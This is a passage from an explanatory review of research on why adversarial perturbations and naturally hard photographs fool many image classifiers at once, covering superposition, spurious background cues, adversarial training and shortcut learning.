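If perturbations transfer because of shared features, a slightly resistant source model should produce ones that transfer better. Springer and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, then tested these perturbations on ordinary networks with other architectures. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of up to about nine brightness levels. Slight resistance in the source model improved untargeted transfer a little and targeted transfer greatly. The best source models were trained against perturbations only an eighth as large as those in the relabelling experiment. Making the source models more resistant than that reduced transfer.

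The original hypothesis doesn't obviously predict this. If perturbations transfer only because they reverse fragile features, then even a small reduction in the source network's reliance on those features might make transfer worse. In Springer and colleagues' version, a little resistance helps because it discourages the network from using the most fragile and least widely shared features.

Another possible explanation is that adversarial training removes bugs as well as fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that adversarially trained networks had fewer bugs within reach of small perturbations. An attack on such a network would have fewer bugs to exploit, so it might transfer better even if the network's robust and fragile features were unrelated.

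### Features that share dimensions

Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and each number is one dimension of the representation. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. Networks can store more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This usually works because few features are active in any one picture, but overlapping features interfere with one another. If the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with a length of one, then reading off feature $j$ gives

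$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The second term is the interference. Suppose 50 other features each have an overlap, $v_j^\top v_i$, of 0.1 with feature $j$. An attacker who activates each of them at strength 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature, or 0.5 in total. The network then behaves as if feature $j$ were partly present.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after every change, so they counted an attack only if it changed the network's prediction without changing the correct answer.

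PGD's perturbations closely matched the ones the researchers calculated from the overlaps. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Transfer depended on how the inputs were correlated. The researchers trained networks from different starting values to fit seven classes into two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and perturbations transferred 5% of the time. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, the rate rose to 33%. In a third setup, the classes formed a ring in which evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together. This forced the networks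 into nearly the same arrangement, and the rate reached 98%.

Each input was evidence for the same class in all three versions, so the data influenced transfer by determining how networks arranged the classes, not by supplying additional fragile clues. The two explanations differ most clearly on this point. Superposition predicts that transfer can change when inputs occur in different combinations, even if each input remains evidence for the same class. It also predicts that vulnerability falls when a layer has more room.

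The explanations partly overlap. Under the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues, the network's own score for a class would count as a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label and interference can reverse it. A better test would be to repeat the fixed relabelling experiment on this artificial task. If a new network learned the correct classes from the relabelled inputs, learning from perturbations would not by itself prove that the original data contained fragile clues.

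#### Does this happen in image classifiers?

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between classes in that layer to predict how a perturbation would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Networks trained from different starting values had similar patterns of overlap, which would be necessary for perturbations to transfer for this reason.

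Two dimensions are far fewer than an ordinary classifier has, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 58.7%. But the researchers saw a similar effect without a narrow layer when they used stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small. The stronger decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

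Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real classifier, so they estimated it using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's output down into separate features. The outputs of adversarially trained ResNet-18s were easier to break down than those of ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as normal ImageNet photographs did.

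Both results are consistent with superposition, but neither shows that it causes real perturbations to transfer. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that their experiments can't measure how much each one matters. They also suggest an explanation for the relabelling experiment: the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from.

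### Attacks on pixels and on internal activations

Two networks can give the same answers but represent a picture differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is why an attack on the pixels can transfer, but an attack that directly changes the numbers inside a network usually can't.

Their mathematical example is a network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network rotates the representation to $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and adjusts the weights to $Q^\top w$. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every picture, and any change to the pixels changes both outputs equally. But adding $\delta$ to the internal representation changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

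If $Q$ is a random rotation and the attack is the best one against the first network, its effect on the second is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. The typical size of that effect, as a fraction of the original, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions. For a layer with 512 dimensions, this is only 3.5%.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting values. They computed single perturbations, each meant to make 20 pictures of one class look like another class. Perturbations applied to the pixels fooled new networks about as often as the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations computed for internal layers fooled the source networks but rarely the new ones. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because representations have had less chance to diverge there.

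However, the pixel perturbations may have been easy to transfer because of their size. The smallest size limit was 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large could add something visible that many networks recognise.

This explanation fits well with superposition. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if two networks in their artificial task have the same arrangement of features except for a rotation, the same attack on the inputs is best for both, because rotation doesn't change the overlaps between features. An attack on the internal numbers would not transfer between these networks unless the rotation happened to leave its effect unchanged. A hypothesis about features of the data doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of attack, because it concerns only patterns in the pictures.

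But Gupta and colleagues' example assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, including perturbed pictures, and separately trained classifiers don't. Nakkiran's attack found pictures that one ResNet-18 misclassified and others of the same design classified correctly. The distinction between pixels and internal activations explains why pixel attacks can transfer at all, but not why real networks so often make errors on the same perturbed pictures.

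## Do the same features make natural photographs fail across models?

Perturbations can transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. Natural hard photographs could fail across models for a similar reason, since networks trained on the same data also learn similar spurious cues. But a feature can be non-robust without being spurious. Slight pixel changes can disrupt the texture of a dog's nose, for example, even though it is part of the dog. A spurious cue can also be robust, as with a snowy background that slight pixel changes cannot turn into a beach.

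### A cue can be robust and still mislead

Suppose that the robust feature in the artificial dataset with 10,000 weak pixels, which is worth $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time, is the background of the picture. Its usefulness is

$$E\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9.$$

An attacker who can shift the background's value by at most 0.1 can lower its usefulness only to 0.8, so the background is robustly useful under the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The pixel average is not, because the same shift reverses it.

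The background points to the wrong class in 5% of the unaltered pictures, so two models that rely only on the background will both misclassify exactly those pictures. Every failure of one model then transfers to the other, even though each model misclassifies only 5% of the pictures overall.

Training a classifier to resist gradient-crafted perturbations can make it vulnerable to unusual backgrounds. On this dataset, an ordinary classifier relies mainly on the pixel average, so unusual backgrounds hardly affect it. After adversarial training, it relies on the background instead, and unusual backgrounds mislead it.

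The common-cause hypothesis can include background cues only if "non-robust" is defined more broadly. The formal definition doesn't specify which changes the attacker may make, so a researcher could allow swapping the background. The worst case for the background cue would then be $-1$ in every picture, which would make it non-robust. But nearly every useful feature fails under some natural change, so nearly every natural error would come from a non-robust feature by definition. The relabelling experiments would also no longer test the hypothesis, because they concern only patterns that a small perturbation can add.

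The wider hypothesis is testable only if it links the two kinds of change. For example, it could predict that when a model becomes less sensitive to small perturbations, it also becomes less sensitive to an object's surroundings.

### Which misleading cues do models share?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several cues that appear to mislead classifiers in ImageNet-A. A classifier labelled a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Networks also seemed to associate leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Pictures with many thin lines often got the label "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, and shadows on the ground often got "sundial". These explanations are plausible, but naming a likely cue doesn't show that it caused the error, and a few examples can't show how common such errors are.

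Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues more systematically in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They reasoned that if a cue is strong enough to mislead a classifier, the classifier should predict the object's class from a photograph that shows the cue without the object.

They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they split the network's score into parts that vary separately across the class's training photographs:

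$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x).$$

Here $f_k$ is the score for class $k$, $c_k$ is a constant and $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of component $l$. One component of the hummingbird score responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs.

The researchers then started from a plain grey picture and adjusted it to maximize each component. If the result mainly showed something other than the object, and the network still assigned it to the class with high confidence, that cue was probably enough to trigger the prediction. One person reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

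To test the cues on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of nine million pictures. For each cue they tried, they took the 625 top-ranked photographs that the ResNet-50 assigned to the class. Between 77 and 179 of these did not contain the object, yet three ordinary networks, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B, all gave them the same wrong label. All four networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Dividing these counts by 625 would not give a transfer rate, because some of the other photographs did show the object.

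A shared cue would explain why four networks give the same wrong answer to a clear photograph of a bird feeder, while general difficulty would not. However, most of these pictures are not natural hard photographs in the strict sense. A photograph of an empty feeder may contain nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, in which case no label would be right. The photographs of bees on a feeder that the networks labelled "hummingbird" are better examples, since "bee" is one of the classes. The networks similarly labelled many fountains with a water jet "fireboat".

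#### How strongly do different models rely on the cues?

Neuhaus and colleagues also built a test set with 75 photographs of each of 100 cues, all without the object itself. They compared these with ordinary test photographs of the class. A model's score is the probability that it is more confident in the class when given a random photograph of the object than when given a random photograph of the cue. A model that ignored the cues should score close to 1.

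| Model | Trained only on standard ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 0.630 | not tested |
| Another adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.651 | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, have their own classes in it, so a network can learn that a feeder is not a hummingbird. This probably explains part of the improvement, but the networks still relied heavily on some cues, such as the flag for "flagpole". Two models trained on two billion captioned pictures did no better, at 0.879 and 0.912.

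The test set makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a photograph qualified only if at least two of the original four networks had predicted the class. The first ResNet-50 in the table was one of those four, but the second was not used in the selection and scored almost as badly. But both are only about 57% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so low confidence in real examples of the class may explain some of their poor scores.

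These cues are not fragile in the way the perturbation hypothesis requires. The researchers used a network that resists small perturbations to find them, and the two such networks in the table were the worst at separating the cues from the objects.

The components also seem to cause the errors, at least partly. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the cue components' positive contributions to the class scores, the first ResNet-50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. They also looked in other networks for internal directions that correlated with the same components across the training photographs. Removing these directions raised the score of VOLO-D5, a relative of the vision transformers, from 0.882 to 0.907, and that of ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.859. The improvements were small but consistent, which suggests that networks of different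 designs represent some of the same cues.

### Does resistance to perturbations help with hard photographs?

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, but it didn't improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. In the 2021 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 2.17% of the photographs and an adversarially trained network 1.68%. If fragile features caused most of the failures, adversarial training should have helped.

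The 2019 version reports a slight improvement instead, but for that version the researchers trained a ResNeXt-50 from scratch on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, with a perturbation limit that varied at random between 0 and 8/255. For the 2021 version they used a model that another group had trained. In the 2019 experiment, adding random noise to the training pictures also helped a little, so some of the gain did not require gradients. Training on ten-step perturbations helped most, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes from 89.2% to 81.9%.

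Both changes are tiny. The fall from 2.17% to 1.68% amounts to about 37 photographs out of 7,500, about as many as a network would get right by guessing. Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, and weaker models tend to score close to chance on ImageNet-A whatever makes them weak. The results therefore can't show whether fragile features play a small part, but they do count against a large one, because adversarial training lets networks classify many perturbed pictures correctly, yet networks trained this way still misclassified more than 98% of ImageNet-A.

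#### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make models depend more on spurious cues. They analyse a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Some of the features determine the right answer, and the others are only correlated with them. For normally distributed data, the loss under the worst allowed perturbation is

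$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the model's error on unperturbed data, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The term $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ penalises large weights, and how it measures their size depends on the attacker's limit.

Suppose a classifier can get the right answer by putting a weight of 1 on a feature of the object, and a background feature is almost a copy of that feature. If the limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation, the penalty uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Splitting the weight equally between the two features lowers that square root from 1 to about 0.71, so training favours using both. The attacker must then spread the perturbation over both features.

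If the limit instead caps the change to each feature separately, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way. The background then has an advantage only if its values are larger. If they are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect on the prediction with a third of the penalty.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ResNets. One test set, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds taken either from photographs of the same class or from random ones. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a model depends on the background. This gap was larger than an ordinary network's in nine of the ten models trained with a limit on the perturbation's overall size, and in five of the ten trained with a cap on the change to each colour value. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of a ResNet-50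 trained with the largest overall limit, which allowed a root-mean-square change of about three brightness levels, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The pattern was similar in a test with land birds and water birds on the wrong kind of background. All ten models with an overall limit lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, and so did six of the ten models with a cap on each value.

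These pictures are composites, but ObjectNet consists of real photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions. Adversarially trained models lost a larger share of their usual accuracy on ObjectNet than normally trained models did. The two groups lost about the same share on photographs with artificial noise or blur, which affect the object and background alike. The extra loss on ObjectNet could come from the unusual viewpoints as well as the backgrounds.

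This is evidence against the wider hypothesis, because models that were less sensitive to small perturbations were often more sensitive to the background. But the effect was inconsistent for models trained with a cap on the change to each colour value, which is the kind of limit used in the 2019 experiment on ImageNet-A. Greater reliance on backgrounds is therefore only a possible explanation for the drop to 1.68%.

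#### A spurious cue that makes a network harder to fool

Moayeri and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, adding a spurious cue and measuring resistance to perturbations. They tinted the CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener. In the version with the strongest link, the tint matched the class 95% of the time, as the background did in the artificial example.

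Networks trained on pictures with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate on tinted test pictures, and the advantage was up to four times as large under attack. The tint raised one colour channel by about 64 brightness levels, far more than a small perturbation could undo. A spurious cue can therefore make a network more resistant to attack if the link also holds in the test pictures.

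The researchers say this result challenges the idea, which they attribute to Ilyas and colleagues among others, that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability. But they acknowledge that the cues in their experiments may differ from the ones that cause vulnerability. If so, the two sets of findings don't conflict, because perturbations can fool a model through faint patterns, while unusual photographs do so through large, visible ones.

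### Does different training data change which photographs fail?

If networks fail on the same photographs because they learned the same cues from the same data, a network trained on different data should fail on different photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues tried different pretraining data with ResNet-50. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of pictures labelled by type of scene, gave an accuracy of 1.56% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the usual 2.17%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave 11.41%, which lowers the transfer rate from 97.8% to 88.6%.

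The Places365 result doesn't fit the prediction, but it isn't decisive. After pretraining, the network still had to learn ImageNet's classes, and it could have picked up the usual cues then.

The ImageNet-21K result fits better and agrees with the finding that the same pretraining reduces reliance on bird feeders and similar cues. But the extra pictures and labels could also have made the network more accurate overall. Taori and colleagues found that, above ResNet-50's level, each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. By that trend, an overall improvement of little more than one point could explain the nine-point gain.

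Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, and accuracy did not improve. If a few cues caused most of the failures, training on 6,000 counterexamples should have weakened their effect. The failures may have many separate causes. The dataset's cap of 15 photographs per confusion makes this more likely, because it limits how often a single cue can produce the same mistake. The training set was also small, with about 30 photographs per class compared with nearly 1,300 in ImageNet.

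Training works differently against perturbations. A network trained on perturbed versions of some pictures becomes much more resistant to perturbations of new pictures, so the perturbations must exploit something common to many pictures.

A more specific experiment tried to reduce reliance on texture by adding Stylized ImageNet to a ResNeXt-50's training data. Stylized ImageNet replaces the texture of each ImageNet photograph with that of a painting, so texture no longer reveals the class. The model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 1.31% to 2.09%, or about 59 more photographs classified correctly. Reliance on texture may explain some of the failures, but discouraging it in this way fixed very few.

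Architecture can matter more than any of these changes to the data. Hendrycks and colleagues added Squeeze-and-Excitation, which strengthens or weakens each of a network's internal channels based on the whole image, to a ResNeXt-101. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by about ten percentage points, but on ordinary photographs of the same classes by less than one. The training photographs were the same, so the data alone cannot determine which failures networks share.

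### Do models that share perturbations also share natural errors?

If the two kinds of failure have a common cause, two models that are vulnerable to the same perturbations should also tend to misclassify the same unaltered photographs.

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) provide half of the necessary data. They compared 69 ImageNet models with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using 50-step PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each pair of models, they attacked only photographs that both classified correctly, averaged the transfer rates in the two directions, and used the logarithm of this average as a measure of similarity.

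| Models compared | Average similarity | Equivalent transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different starting values | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50s with different settings, such as the learning rate | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50s with different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| The 69 different architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

The evidence on natural errors is less direct. Hwang and colleagues combined the predictions of two models and measured how far the combined error rate fell below the models' average. Models that make different errors can correct each other, so a large reduction suggests little overlap. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between similarity and error reduction was −0.32. Models that shared perturbations therefore tended to share natural errors, but similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in error reduction.

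The researchers also sorted the models into ten clusters by similarity. Combining five models from one cluster reduced the error rate by 12.6%, compared with 14.1% for models from five different clusters and 14.0% for a random selection. Fewer photographs fooled every model in a group when the models came from more clusters. These differences are in the direction we would expect from a common cause, but the effect is small.

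Architecture could produce the correlation without any shared features. The type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, best predicted whether perturbations transferred, and it could affect natural errors for a separate reason.

The two kinds of overlap also seem to respond differently to changes in the model. Meding and colleagues found a kappa of around 0.7 for natural errors whether two networks differed in architecture, training method or only starting values. For perturbations, the overlap in the table drops from 69% to 15%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks, and the 69 architectures probably vary more than those of Meding and colleagues. But if the same features caused both kinds of failure, a change that removes most of the overlap in one should noticeably reduce the overlap in the other.

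A direct test would measure both quantities for the same pairs of models. It would compare pairs with the same two architectures but different training data to rule out architecture as the explanation.

### The case for a common cause

These results are evidence against the idea that the same features cause both kinds of failure. They are consistent with a weaker hypothesis, that both result from the same learning process. Ordinary training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the labels, whether a faint texture or a snowy background, and networks trained in similar ways will learn similar patterns.

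*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) develops this view. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network was accurate on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location rather than their shape.

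"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes both a grass background, when a model uses it to recognise cows, and a fine pattern that people can barely see as shortcuts. It interprets adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. It recommends testing for shortcut learning with both adversarial attacks, which present the worst case for a particular model, and ImageNet-A, a collection of worst-case natural images.

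This hypothesis is consistent with the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. If training removes the benefit of one shortcut, a network may rely on another that still predicts the labels. The hypothesis can also explain why architecture matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from learning the location rule for stars and moons. They add that the cross-entropy loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that enlarging a dataset rarely removes its shortcuts.

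The shortcut hypothesis predicts little about particular images. A shortcut is any feature that works in ordinary tests and fails elsewhere, so the concept alone does not imply that models vulnerable to the same perturbations will fail on the same photographs.

#### A geometric link between ordinary errors and perturbations

Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on randomly corrupted images and errors on adversarially perturbed images come from the same phenomenon. Their argument concerns noisy images, not unaltered photographs.

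Suppose a network's decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from a picture. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value pushes the picture across the boundary with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is only $2.33\sigma$ away. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or $388\sigma$. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary can therefore cross it while being more than 160 times smaller than the noise.

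On this view, it is unsurprising that small perturbations fool a network that makes even occasional errors on noisy images. To explain why the same perturbations fool other networks, we must also assume that different networks have decision boundaries in similar places. The argument also doesn't explain errors on a clear photograph of a dragonfly beside a yellow shovel, where the problem is not random noise.

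Gilmer et al. expect models that better resist perturbations to also perform better on realistic corruptions. Moayeri and colleagues did not find this in the adversarially trained ResNets they tested, whose accuracy on corrupted photographs fell roughly in line with their ordinary accuracy.

### Shared difficulty and gaps in the data

Natural failures can also transfer without any misleading feature. Fog hides the same details from every network, and selecting photographs for difficulty raises the transfer rate even if models otherwise err independently. Some photographs may show things that are rare in the training data, such as the toaster in translucent shrink wrap that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Networks may fail to recognise it because they were trained on too few wrapped toasters, even if the wrapping doesn't suggest any particular wrong class.

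Gaps of this kind would explain why training on most of ImageNet-A didn't help networks classify the rest, because learning to recognise wrapped toasters doesn't help a network recognise a swimming alligator. They would also explain why networks trained on much larger and more varied data now recognise most of the photographs. Shared cues better explain cases where different networks all give the same wrong answer, as with the bird feeders.

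Many failures may require both a misleading cue and an object that is hard to recognise. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for two classes on a logarithmic scale, and the object and the background provide independent evidence. A background that matches the class 95% of the time contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. If a clear view of the object contributes 6 in favour of the right class, an unusual background reduces the total to 3.1 and the network is still right. If fog reduces the object's contribution to 1, the total with the unusual background is −1.9 and the network is wrong. The foggy photograph would have scored 3.9 with the usual background, so the failure depends on the fog and the background together. Other networks that use the same cue will tend to make the same mistake.

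An experiment could separate these causes by placing each ImageNet-A object on a background typical of its class, then on a neutral one, while keeping the object's size and sharpness the same. A mistake that disappears only with the typical background would suggest that the network needed context to recognize the object, while one that disappears with both would suggest that the original background was misleading or distracting.

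The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who cropped photographs by hand to remove much of the background. This fixed only about 17% of ResNet-50's failures, so backgrounds don't seem to be the main cause. However, a rectangular crop leaves some of the surroundings in place and doesn't remove misleading colours or textures on the object itself.
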